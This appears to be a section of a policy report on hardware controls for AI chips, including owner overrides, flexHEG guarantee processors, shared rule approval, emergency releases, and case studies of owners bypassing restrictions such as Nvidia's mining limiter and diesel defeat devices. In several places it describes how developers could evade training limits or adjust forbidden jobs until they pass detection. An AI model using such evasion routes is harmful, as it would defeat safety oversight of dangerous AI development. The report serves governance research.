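Foreign cloud companies had no say when Nvidia made Fleet Intelligence compulsory for them. In 2003 Schoen proposed the owner override, which would let only the owner set aside what a device enforces or reports, to keep PC owners out of a similar position. But an override would also defeat a chip meant to stop unsafe AI work, so designers of such chips have looked for other ways to protect owners.

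### How the override would work

Suppose a bank's website accepts only Microsoft's browser and requires remote attestation, so a customer with a rival browser can't pass it off as Microsoft's. Schoen, in *Give TCPA an Owner Override*, describes a way around this:

1. The website asks the computer for a signed report of its software.
2. The customer, who has to be physically at the computer, proves to the chip that they own it.
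3. The customer chooses what the chip will report, in this case the measurements of a computer running Microsoft's browser.
4. The chip signs this report as usual. The bank can't distinguish it from an accurate one and lets the customer in.

A virus can't falsify the report as the owner can, because it isn't physically present at the computer and can't prove ownership. If it alters the browser, the next report shows the change, and the bank can warn the customer or stop sending account details. Attestation would therefore still reveal tampering that the owner doesn't know about. A company could also keep checking its staff's laptops, since it owns them and its employees couldn't falsify the reports. But a customer who routinely sends the bank a false report would presumably hide a later infection too.

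The bank can no longer rely on the report if the customer might want to deceive it. Schoen noted that games companies also couldn't use attestation to stop cheating, and film companies couldn't use it to enforce copy protection. Research projects that borrow volunteers' computers couldn't be sure that the volunteers returned honest results. Schoen accepted these losses because ordinary PCs had never offered such guarantees. The companies designing the chips resisted the idea.

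### Objections from 2003

The blog post *EFF Report on Trusted Computing* (Unlimited Freedom, 2003) compared the override to letting anyone forge certificates, and argued that it would be simpler to leave attestation out. This overstates the problem, because only the owner could forge a report, and attestation would still be useful to an employer or to a bank checking for viruses. But the objection holds when the recipient of a report distrusts the owner.

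The post also challenged Schoen's claim that owners would lose nothing. Attestation might make possible new services that some owners would want but that companies wouldn't offer if customers could cheat. For example, an honest player who wants proof that opponents aren't cheating has to accept a check that the player can't falsify either.

Two critics doubted that the override would prevent lock-in. Unlimited Freedom blamed lock-in mainly on sealed storage, which lets a program encrypt files so that no rival program can open them. The program can do this without sending a report to anyone. Bechtold's *Owner Override*, a post for Stanford's Center for Internet and Society, described a similar trick. A website could deal only with browsers that have a certain secret, and sealed storage could restrict that secret to the approved browser. The owner could falsify the report but would still lack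 the secret.

Bechtold added that laws against bypassing copy protection might make an override illegal in some cases. The same laws weaken a suggestion from a reader who commented on Freedom to Tinker's *Fixing Trusted Computing* (2003), a post that endorsed Schoen's idea. The reader expected owners to fit their own override, like the "mod chips" that defeat restrictions on games consoles. Someone replied that the law could deter people from supplying such parts, that attacking hardware costs far more than attacking software, and that later chips might be harder to modify.

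### Bechtold's alternative

Bechtold suggested regulating what companies do with the reports. Companies would always receive accurate reports but could refuse a customer only for security reasons. AOL, which ran a popular messaging service, could then have blocked a program with a security flaw, but not Yahoo's program just because Yahoo was a competitor. Similarly, the settlement of the American antitrust case against Microsoft had already let the company withhold some technical information from rivals to protect security, but not merely to prevent competition.

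Bechtold saw two weaknesses in this plan. Governments might not pass such a law soon, especially in the United States, and companies could present an attack on a competitor as a security measure. The court that approved the Microsoft settlement had also noticed the second problem. Bechtold did not decide between the law and the override.

For AI chips, the legal approach has the advantage that reports stay accurate. A law could let a regulator use the reports to check compliance with a training limit but forbid the regulator to pass trade secrets to a competitor. But if the law were American, an owner in Malaysia would depend on American courts to enforce it.

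### Why an override defeats a safety rule

An owner override is the feature most likely to make owners accept a lock on their chips, but it also lets them get around the lock. A developer that wants to train a model beyond a legal limit on computation could use the override to make its chips ignore the limit or report a smaller total. The lock therefore can't stop developers that intend to break the rule, and they are the only ones it needs to stop.

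A design could narrow the conflict by letting owners break a rule but not hide that they had done so. Owners could also keep a full override for functions that serve only them. For example, a company could relax a rule it wrote for its own AI agents, as long as no public rule depended on it.

### Published designs

In FlexHEG, a second chip called a guarantee processor checks an AI chip's work. The design relies heavily on openness. Petrie and Aarne suggest publishing the processor's design and comparing it with physical scans of randomly chosen chips. An owner could then find out whether the chip contains a hidden switch, but would gain no power to change the rules.

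Aarne and Petrie give the example of testing one finished device in every 1,000. If someone had altered 1,000 devices, inspectors would have a 63% chance of picking at least one. With 100 altered devices, the chance falls to about 10%. Sampling is therefore better at catching a flaw in a whole production line than a flaw aimed at a single buyer. Aarne and Petrie would also distribute devices to customers at random to make such targeting harder.

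The inspectors would have to check more than the design. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (2025), which proposes spreading thousands of small security circuits through a chip, notes that outsiders' trust would depend on a detailed investigation of the design, the manufacturing and the loading of the keys. A chip could match its published design and still be unsafe for its owner if someone at the factory had kept a copy of its key.

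Letting owners inspect a rule carries little risk when the rule only counts operations, because knowing the limit doesn't help anyone exceed it. The risk is greater when the chip has to recognise a type of work from its pattern. Petrie and Aarne warn that an owner could keep adjusting a forbidden job until it passed the test. Keeping the test secret would make this harder, but then the owner couldn't inspect it.

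### Rules that several parties must approve

A guarantee processor could be designed to accept a new rule only after enough named parties had signed it. In Aarne and Petrie's basic version, these parties are a few major states or blocs, and all of them must agree, so each can veto rules aimed at its own companies. This protects the companies only indirectly, although Aarne and Petrie think some multinationals might be powerful enough to negotiate a vote.

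If every state must agree, new rules come slowly, and the state least worried about a risk decides how strict they are. Majority voting would be faster but would leave some states unprotected. If a rule needed seven votes out of ten, a state with four votes could block it, but the others could outvote a state with three and slow down a type of chip used mainly by that state.

The chips would stop when their rules expired, so one state could refuse to sign the next version and demand concessions from everyone else. Aarne and Petrie would let some of the approvers extend the old rules. A state that could do this alone might agree to a stricter rule in public and secretly keep its own data centres on the old one. If an extension needed two of three approvers, any two could still threaten the third.

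Letting several bodies license chips can make a shutdown less likely or more likely, depending on whether a chip needs approval from one of them or all of them. Petrie and colleagues describe operating licences that any one of several governments could issue, so all of them would have to refuse before the chips stopped. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* mentions the reverse, where several independent bodies would have to agree before a chip could run, so any one of them could stop it. *Resourced Authority* (2026), a proposal for governing AI agents, says that whoever holds the key that signs the licences is the governing authority. It suggests that representatives of the people affected could share the key, or that a regulator or an escrow agent could hold it.

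The Clipper chip is a discouraging precedent, because the plan to split its keys between two agencies did not win people over. This was perhaps because both agencies belonged to the government that wanted to eavesdrop. Splitting control probably reassures owners only if the parties sharing it have different interests.

### Work that nobody can forbid

A chip could keep a permanent list of permitted work and fall back on it whenever its licence or rules expired. Petrie and colleagues suggest two kinds of entry. The first is any work on a group of chips too small to be dangerous, as long as the group's outside connection is too slow for it to join a larger group. The second is a specific program that an authority has signed as safe, such as an approved AI model running with its safeguards.

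A hospital could then keep using an approved model during a dispute over its licence. A company that trains the most advanced models would gain much less, because its main work would be too large to qualify for the list.

A mistaken entry on the list would weaken enforcement. People may discover how to misuse a model only long after its approval, when nobody could withdraw the permission. Petrie and Aarne add that fixing a security flaw in the fallback rules would require the owners' cooperation. It would also be hard to decide how much to permit, because a longer list would protect owners better but leave less for the rules to control.

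### A tamper response that nobody can trigger remotely

Petrie and colleagues would keep flexHEG's tamper sensors, and the mechanism that can destroy the AI chip, completely separate from the guarantee processor, so that nobody, including a hacker or hostile government, could remotely trigger the destruction of a data centre's chips. This wouldn't weaken enforcement, because the mechanism only has to react to physical attacks on the case.

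It answers only part of Nvidia's complaint that kill switches create "single points of failure". An authority could still stop the chips by letting their licences expire, although a new licence would make them work again. A faulty sensor could also ruin a chip that nobody had touched.

Owners may also object to the sealed case because they couldn't open it for repairs. Petrie and Aarne suggest that a case holding many chips could include spares, so that it would keep working after a few chips failed. This would reduce the nuisance, but the owner would have to pay for the spares.

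### Reports without blocking

FlexHEG chips could also verify what their owner does without blocking any jobs. The owner would know what each report contained and decide whether to send it, but couldn't falsify it. This is almost the reverse of Schoen's override, which lets owners mislead a distant party about their software. Owners could also choose when to install updates, since each report would show which version of the rules the chip had checked.

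Enforcement would then depend on what happens to owners who break the rules or refuse to report. A government could fine a company or cut off its supply of chips. These penalties would do little against a terrorist group with smuggled chips, or a state that moved chips to a secret data centre and claimed to have lost them.

Aarne and Petrie nevertheless think that states would probably keep to an agreement more reliably if it were based on reports rather than automatic blocking. If one state cheated, the others could respond immediately, because their chips would have no locks. With automatic blocking, a state that secretly found a bypass could gain a lead while its rivals' chips were still restricted. But an agreement based on reports could collapse very quickly, since every state would already have unrestricted chips.

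The technology isn't ready for either approach. Ansari reviewed 20 ways of governing AI through hardware and found that the ones a treaty would need most are among the least mature. These include blocking, counting a chip's operations, and proving how a model was trained.

Reports also leave owners open to the pressure Schoen described, since an owner who can refuse only by giving up new chips doesn't have much choice.

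### Emergency release and appeal

An emergency release would let the owner briefly lift a block, but the chip would keep a record of it that the owner could not erase. Petrie and Aarne describe a suitable log, though for a different purpose. It stays on the device, like an aircraft's black box, until investigators need it after an incident.

How much an override would weaken the restriction depends on what the owner could do before the block returned. If the chip allowed one 24-hour release every three months, it would be unrestricted about 1% of the time, which would add little to a training run lasting months. But if the rule was meant to keep a dangerous model on approved chips, a single release might be long enough to copy the model elsewhere, and investigators could use the log only to learn what had happened.

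An appeal would instead let the owner ask someone else to overturn a refusal. This would be most useful when an authority judges owners individually, as with licences. Petrie and colleagues want such authorities to be able to prove which licences they have issued, and an owner could use those records to show that a competitor had received better treatment. Keeping the chip blocked during the appeal would not weaken enforcement, but it would make an innocent owner wait, while letting the chip work would allow a guilty owner to appeal just to gain time.

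Professional drone pilots complained about DJI's blocks even though they could apply to have them lifted, which suggests that a slow appeal won't satisfy people. Being able to lift the blocks immediately would have suited the pilots better.

### A later update could withdraw the promise

An authority might promise never to block certain work and then change its mind. Petrie and Aarne point out that an update could even change who has to approve the next update. So a protection that exists only in replaceable software lasts only as long as the people who control the updates want it to.

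David Dalrymple, who came up with flexHEG, originally wanted its rules to limit all future rules. For example, they might have blocked any update that forced a chip to report to an authority. Petrie and colleagues, who include Dalrymple, now think this is probably infeasible, at least in early versions. Engineers would have to define terms such as "backdoor" and "kill switch" precisely enough for a machine to recognise them in any future rule. The software that applied the definitions could never change, so it would have to be correct from the start. Even if all this worked, the rule-makers might not agree to limit their own power.

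A simpler promise is that the rules can only become looser. The maker could keep it by letting owners decline updates, so that no owner had to accept a new restriction. But the authorities then couldn't respond to a newly discovered danger or force owners to fix a security flaw. Aarne and Petrie think this might suit a system that began with very strict rules, perhaps after a serious AI accident, and gradually permitted more.

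Physical features are harder to withdraw. If a chip has no wire between the guarantee processor and the tamper response, an update can't add one. But a supplier can change its terms without changing the chip, as Nvidia did with Fleet Intelligence. An owner who wants protection from that needs a contract or a law as well as a well-designed chip.

Petrie and colleagues conclude that the best way to avoid forcing a chip's owner to report is to use the chip only for verification, perhaps with commitments the owner chooses, and to make no updates compulsory. This would give up automatic enforcement against anyone who hadn't agreed to it.

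### Which worries do these choices answer?

| Worry | Where it arose | Most relevant design choice | How well does it answer the worry? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The chip has a hidden function | China's questions about Nvidia's H20 | Published designs and sampled chips | Well, if the buyer also trusts the checks on keys and manufacturing |
| The list of forbidden things will grow | Apple's photo check | Approval by several parties | Partly, since the parties may agree to extend it |
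| The device stops lawful activity | Seat-belt interlock and DJI's flight limits | Reports without blocking, or an emergency release | Well, if the release is quick |
| Someone disables the device remotely | Nvidia's case against kill switches | A separate tamper response and a list of permitted work | Partly, since other work could still stop |
| A voluntary feature becomes compulsory | Fleet Intelligence | None of these alone | Poorly, since a supplier can change its terms |

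Owners' behavior best supports reporting without blocking, because drivers left the persistent seat-belt warning in place more often than the interlock. The comparison with AI chips is loose, because a driver who ignored the warning mostly endangered people in the same car, while a company that ignores an AI rule could endanger everyone.

There is less evidence on the other choices. Clipper and DJI show that weak versions of shared control and appeal can fail, but not that better versions would succeed. Openness may matter less for a rule that rarely affects anyone, such as Photoshop's secret banknote check. The historical cases show why owners might want permanently permitted work, separate tamper responses and logged emergency releases, but nobody has tested whether these features would persuade AI companies or governments to accept a restrictive chip.

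## What does acceptance predict about compliance?

An owner who dislikes a restriction may still leave it alone, and one who approves of it in a survey may remove it once it gets in the way. Owners, voters and buyers can each cause a restriction to fail, so it also matters which of them accept it.

### Bypass, repeal and switching

Owners can bypass a restriction. The law and the product stay the same, but the device no longer does what the rule requires. Only a few skilled people have to find a bypass, because others can then copy or buy it.

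Voters or legislators can repeal a restriction, as Congress did with the seat-belt interlock. Repeal frees every owner, including those who would never have tampered with the restriction. Repair laws do something similar on a smaller scale by limiting what a maker's locks may do.

Buyers can also switch to a product without the restriction, as Chinese companies can by buying Chinese AI chips instead of Nvidia's. They can do this without breaking a rule or getting a law changed, as long as a good enough alternative exists.

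One kind of failure can lead to another. If many owners bypass a restriction, legislators may decide that it isn't worth keeping. If a government cracks down on bypasses, some buyers may switch to another product instead. Surveys of owners are most useful for predicting bypass, and surveys of voters for predicting repeal. Neither predicts switching well, since people often object to a restriction and buy the product anyway.

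### When is a bypass worth it?

In a simple model, an owner bypasses a restriction when:

value of the blocked use > effort + expected penalty + services lost + reluctance

- Effort is the time and money the bypass takes, including the risk of ruining the device.
- The expected penalty is the chance of getting caught multiplied by the cost of the punishment. A 1% chance of a $5,000 fine counts as $50.
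- Services lost are things like updates, the warranty or future supplies.
- Reluctance is the smallest payment that would persuade the owner to break the rule if doing so cost nothing else. It is larger when the owner thinks the rule is fair.

Acceptance affects compliance mainly by changing how reluctant people are to bypass a restriction. The table uses only invented numbers to apply the model to a hobbyist who wants to run a blocked AI job on one graphics card and a company that wants to run an unlicensed training job on 10,000 chips.

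| Invented figures | Hobbyist with one card | Company with 10,000 chips |
|---|---|---|
| Value of the blocked use | $200 | $200 million |
| Effort | $60 | $20 million |
| Expected penalty | $5 (0.1% chance of losing $5,000) | $50 million (10% chance of losing $500 million) |
| Services lost | $35 | $30 million |
| Gain from a bypass, before reluctance | $100 | $100 million |
| Reluctance if the rule seems fair | $150 | $5 million |
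| Decision if the rule seems fair | Complies | Bypasses |
| Decision if reluctance is zero | Bypasses | Bypasses |

Opinion of the rule determines whether the hobbyist complies, but not whether the company does. The company's $5 million figure assumes that ten people make the decision and that each would need $500,000 to break a rule they considered fair. Reluctance grows with the number of people who decide, while the value of the blocked use grows with the number of chips. A company may well worry more than a hobbyist about the law or its reputation, but the model counts those worries as penalties and lost services because they would matter even if everyone at the company thought the rule was foolish.

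The company responds more to the risk of getting caught than the hobbyist does. If that risk rose from 10% to 40%, the company's expected penalty would rise to $200 million and the bypass would no longer be profitable. Quadrupling the hobbyist's risk would add only $15 to the hobbyist's expected penalty.

Large owners also have more reason to develop a bypass. Suppose the company's $20 million of effort consists of $10 million to find the bypass and $1,000 to apply it to each chip. With only 100 chips, the blocked use would be worth $2 million at the same rate, less than the cost of finding the bypass. The hobbyist can manage with $60 of effort only because someone else has already found it.

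Real owners don't calculate this carefully. Many drivers who wanted to disable a working seat-belt interlock never got round to it, so a restriction can survive even when disabling it takes little effort. An owner who resents a restriction may also feel the opposite of reluctance and enjoy defeating it, as the theory of reactance would suggest.

### Nvidia's limit on cryptocurrency mining

In early 2021, gamers had trouble finding graphics cards, partly because cryptocurrency miners, who earn digital coins by having computers perform huge numbers of calculations, were buying them in bulk. Nvidia responded by limiting how fast a new gaming card, the RTX 3060, could mine the cryptocurrency Ethereum. The card went on sale on February 25 with its mining efficiency cut by about half, according to *Cryptominers have already cracked Nvidia's RTX 3060 hash rate limiter*.

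Nvidia said the mining limit was meant to get "more GeForce cards at better prices into the hands of gamers", as quoted in PC Gamer's *Nvidia's GPU mining limiter has been fully unlocked*. The limit also helped Nvidia, which had begun selling separate cards for miners, but it didn't benefit owners who wanted to mine.

The original limit lasted about a month. Nvidia had said that owners would not be able to restore full mining speed by going back to older software, according to XDA Developers' *Ethereum mining restrictions on NVIDIA GeForce RTX 3060 unlocked*. Then Nvidia released developer software that removed the limit in some configurations. HotHardware's *NVIDIA Confirms GeForce RTX 3060 ETH Mining Limiter Was Accidentally Deactivated* reports that Nvidia called this a mistake and withdrew the software, but that copies were already circulating.

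A revised limit on later cards held longer. Miners first recovered up to 70% of full speed, and a complete bypass took almost a year, according to Club386's *Miners rejoice, gamers despair as NiceHash announces 100% LHR unlock*. The bypass raised one high-end card's speed from 80 million to nearly 117 million calculations a second, according to ForkLog, a cryptocurrency news site. Nvidia put a third version of the limit on two cards it launched in 2022. Soon after the complete bypass in May that year, miners could run those cards at 90% of full speed, according to Tom's Hardware's *NiceHash Announces 90% LHRv3 Unlock for RTX 3050 and 3080 12GB*.

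The model fits this case well. Bypassing the limit earned miners money every day, and they probably faced little risk of punishment and had little reason to think the limit fair. Most of them needed almost no effort once NiceHash, a mining company, built the bypass into its app. Gamers may have approved of the limit, but their approval did little to protect it because they weren't the ones trying to mine.

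The delay may still have been useful. Ethereum stopped relying on miners in September 2022, about four months after the complete bypass, so the revised limit worked at least partly for most of the time it was needed. These reports don't show whether gamers got more cards as a result. A limit on AI training might have to last for many years. But Nvidia's gaming cards had nothing like flexHEG's sealed case, so they are weak evidence of how long that design would last.

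### Emissions controls on diesel trucks

American diesel trucks have filters, catalysts and software that reduce pollution. Federal law forbids anyone to remove or disable these controls, or to sell "defeat devices" that do so. The controls mainly protect people who breathe the exhaust, while the owner pays to maintain them.

The best count comes from *Tampered Diesel Pickup Trucks* (2020), a report by the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), which enforces the law. It estimates that 557,478 large diesel pickups had their emissions controls removed between 2009 and 2019, about 15% of such trucks that originally had them. According to EPA, some people do this to avoid the cost and time of maintenance, and others want more power, better fuel economy or a customised truck.

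The agency worked from sales records and assumed that each device sold meant one truck without controls. Confirmed sales account for 352,109 trucks, or 9%, and EPA extrapolated the rest. The agency warns that its figure counts what its investigators found and is not an estimate for the whole country. The count leaves out 12 product lines with no sales data, trucks with only some of their controls disabled, and every other type of vehicle. The percentage is approximate because it compares 11 years of removals with the trucks registered in a single year, 2016.

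The true tampering rate could be as high as 40% of all diesel trucks, according to an EPA podcast (2023) about a report by the agency's inspector general. That figure is one staff member's estimate and includes partial tampering. Even at 40%, most owners would have left their controls alone.

EPA estimated that 18.6% of all large diesel pickups in North Dakota had lost their emissions controls, compared with 1.8% in California. Federal law was the same in both states, but California regularly tests these trucks' emissions and North Dakota doesn't, so owners are more likely to get caught in California. Opinions about pollution rules probably differ too, and EPA's figures can't separate the two explanations.

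About half of the removals involved trucks no more than three years old, so many owners didn't wait for the controls to wear out. Mechanics convicted of tampering often say they were helping people who couldn't afford repairs, but repair costs are less likely to explain removals from nearly new trucks, which may still have been under warranty.

Some owners paid one business up to $4,500 a truck to disable the controls, and the business took in $4.3 million in two years (Reichley, 2026, *Enforcement rollback, Trump pardons for diesel ‘defeat devices’ raise pollution concern*). In 2020 an individual who tampered with a truck risked a civil penalty of up to $4,819, but federal investigators concentrated on manufacturers, sellers and repair shops. If an owner had a 1% chance of paying the full amount, the expected penalty would be about $48.

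Focusing on suppliers made sense because there were few of them. EPA traced the devices behind its estimate to 28 manufacturers. Investigators connected one man to the sale or installation of more than 250,000 devices between 2014 and 2019, and he and his company faced $10 million in civil and criminal penalties (Guillén, 2026, *Trump issues Clean Air Act pardons for diesel mechanics*).

### How enforcement weakened

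EPA began its campaign against defeat devices during Donald Trump's first term and made them a national priority for 2020 to 2023. It returned them to ordinary enforcement status for 2024 to 2027. SEMA News' *Aftermarket Defeat Devices Removed From EPA's Top Enforcement Priorities List*, from a trade association for car-parts companies, attributes the change partly to the industry's commitment to following the rules.

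The larger change came in January 2026, during Trump's second term, when the Justice Department told prosecutors to drop criminal cases over defeat devices. CBS News' *Justice Dept. kills cases cracking down on auto emissions cheating* reports that the order could affect more than a dozen pending cases and over 20 investigations. E&E News' *DOJ ends criminal prosecutions of vehicle emissions ‘defeat devices’* notes that the government can still seek civil penalties. Fleet Maintenance's *DOJ won’t pursue jail time for diesel deleting* puts these penalties at $45,268 for each tampered engine and $4,527 for each sale of a device.

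In June Trump also told the EPA not to prioritise civil cases against people who try in good faith to restore their own vehicles to their original condition (Marquette, 2026, *Trump directs rollback of emissions penalties for those who fix cars*). That wording doesn't cover people who remove working emissions controls. But a few days later Trump pardoned nine people convicted of tampering offences, including the man connected to 250,000 devices, and described their crimes as "fixing their car".

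In July EPA proposed removing part of the restriction itself, as Wolfe (2026) reports in *EPA finally unveils relaxed NOx rule*. Many diesel trucks use a fluid that helps clean the exhaust, and the engine loses power if the fluid runs out, which works somewhat like an interlock. The proposal would abolish this slowdown. Eight environmental groups objected in NRDC's *Comments on Proposed Rule, Amendments and Nonconformance Penalties* (2026) that this would encourage tampering. They calculate that in a hypothetical scenario where 2% of heavy vehicles ran without the fluid, total nitrogen oxide emissions from heavy vehicles could be up to 38% higher between 2027 and 2055.

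Truck owners' dislike of the controls may have contributed to these changes, but the administration was also loosening many other environmental rules. The ban on tampering remains in force, so a later president could resume prosecutions. It is too early to tell whether more owners have removed their controls since January.

The controls have lasted for decades despite widespread bypass, longer than the seat-belt interlock did. This may be because most owners rarely notice them or because people outside the truck benefit from them.

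### What smuggled AI chips cost

The prices that Chinese buyers pay for chips smuggled past American export rules give some idea of what access to blocked computing is worth.

A server with eight B300 chips, among Nvidia's most powerful, leaves the factory in the United States at about $550,000. Caijing's *倒卖B300*, an October 2026 investigation by a Chinese business magazine, gives the prices that sellers in Shenzhen quoted during the year:

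| Date in 2026 | Quoted price in yuan | Approximate price in dollars | Multiple of the factory price |
|---|---|---|---|
| April | 5.5 to 7 million | $0.8 to $1.0 million | 1.5 to 1.9 |
| September | More than 15 million | $2.2 million | 4 |
| October 10 | More than 17 million | $2.5 million | 4.6 |

*Export-banned Nvidia Blackwell B300 servers are openly for sale in China* (Ferreira, 2026) reports that the price of a server there had reached as much as $3.4 million by late November, five to six times the American price. That is a premium of about $2.8 million a server, or $350,000 a chip. The invented company in the worked example valued its blocked use at only $20,000 a chip.

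These are asking prices, and many deals never happen. Caijing followed a broker who spent two months looking for B300s without completing a sale. One evening he waited outside a hotel where an owner of B300s was supposedly staying, and found 40 or 50 other middlemen there. The price also has to cover the smugglers' risks. And a buyer in China pays for the whole chip, whereas an AI safety rule might block only a few of its uses. The premium therefore suggests that some buyers would pay a great deal to get around a restriction, but it doesn't measure what they would pay to defeat a safety lock.

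Tighter enforcement can make smuggling harder and more profitable at the same time. In June, after a crackdown, the price of five-year-old A100 servers in China tripled to as much as $82,000, according to *China black market Nvidia prices rocket in wake of smuggling crackdown* (James, 2026). After the November rules on Chinese companies that rent chips abroad, sellers reportedly put thousands of B300s on the market, and one vendor in Shenzhen also admitted selling to Russians and Iranians, according to *US moves to ‘close off indirect access’ as Nvidia B300s hit resale* (Stan, 2026).

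Few of the buyers seem very reluctant. For Gamers Nexus' *The NVIDIA AI GPU Black Market* (2025), reporters spoke to middlemen, users and repair shops across Asia and concluded that people in China regard the trade as an ordinary market. These interviews aren't a survey, but it makes sense that people would feel little obligation to obey a rival country's rule directed against them.

Nvidia has tried to make cloud companies fear losing its business. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *Nvidia targets China's AI workarounds by imposing strict limits* that Nvidia told foreign cloud companies to earn at least 51% of their revenue outside China. In the model, the risk of losing services could deter a company from refusing, even if it thought the rule unfair.

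### The typical owner and the least willing one

Surveys and sales figures mostly describe the typical owner. But a safety rule may have to stop the owner least willing to obey it, who may not resemble the typical owner.

How much this matters depends on how much harm one violation can do. If each car without a working seat belt warning puts only its own occupants at risk, a rule that 95% of owners obey delivers most of its benefit. Suppose instead that 20 developers have enough chips to train a dangerous AI model, and that one such model could cause a catastrophe. If each developer independently has a 95% chance of complying, the chance that all 20 comply is 0.95^20, or about 36%. If each has a 99% chance, it is only about 82%.

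Diesel trucks fall in between. According to EPA, a truck with its emissions controls removed emits 30 to 300 times as much nitrogen oxide as before. The agency estimates that the 15% of trucks without controls pollute as much as more than nine million additional trucks with controls would, although only about 3.8 million such trucks were on the road. A small minority of owners can therefore undo much of what everyone else's compliance achieves.

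Few owners could break an AI training limit on a dangerous scale, but those few have the money and skill to attack the hardware. O'Gara and colleagues want any restriction to withstand attackers like these.

When most owners accept a restriction, the least willing owner can gain more by breaking it. For example, a developer that breaks a limit on training gains a bigger lead if all the others obey it.

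A survey showing that 90% of chip owners accept a restriction would therefore be weak evidence about whether the restriction could prevent a catastrophe. The other 10% might own a few old chips, or they might include a government with several large data centres. Researchers would need to know who these owners were, what they wanted to do and what they could afford.

### What wide acceptance still buys

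Acceptance can reduce the supply of bypass tools. Suppose a tool for gaming cards costs $1 million to develop and sells for $50, so the developer needs 20,000 customers to break even. If 100,000 people own the card and 30% want the tool, the developer will make a profit. If only 5% want it, the developer will lose most of the money and probably won't start. In the actual cases of the mining limit and the diesel trucks, many owners would have had to find a bypass themselves without NiceHash or the 28 device makers.

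A rich company or a government could still pay for its own bypass, but it would have to develop one from scratch instead of buying a tool that thousands of hobbyists had already tested. That takes time and requires more people who might talk.

Acceptance also makes cheating easier to detect. Suppose an agency can inspect 20 data centres a year. If 200 look suspicious, each has a 10% chance of an inspection, but if only 20 do, the agency can inspect them all.

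Employees may matter even more. A company that bypassed the restriction on 10,000 chips could hardly hide it from its own engineers. Suppose 50 people would have to know, and each has a 0.2% chance of reporting it. The chance that at least one reports it is about 10%, which matches the risk of getting caught in the worked example. If the employees believe in the rule and each has a 1% chance of reporting, the overall chance rises to about 39%, enough to make the bypass unprofitable. So acceptance could influence a company through its employees' willingness to report a bypass rather than its executives' consciences. The effect would be weaker in a country where reporting a secret government project is dangerous.

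Finally, acceptance can help a mandate last. Legislators can repeal a mandate even if nobody can break the lock it requires, and a law against tampering has little force if prosecutors stop bringing cases. Public support makes both less likely, but only if people care enough to act on it. Far more Americans breathe diesel exhaust than own a diesel truck, yet in 2026 their government made it less legally risky to sell tools that remove emissions controls.
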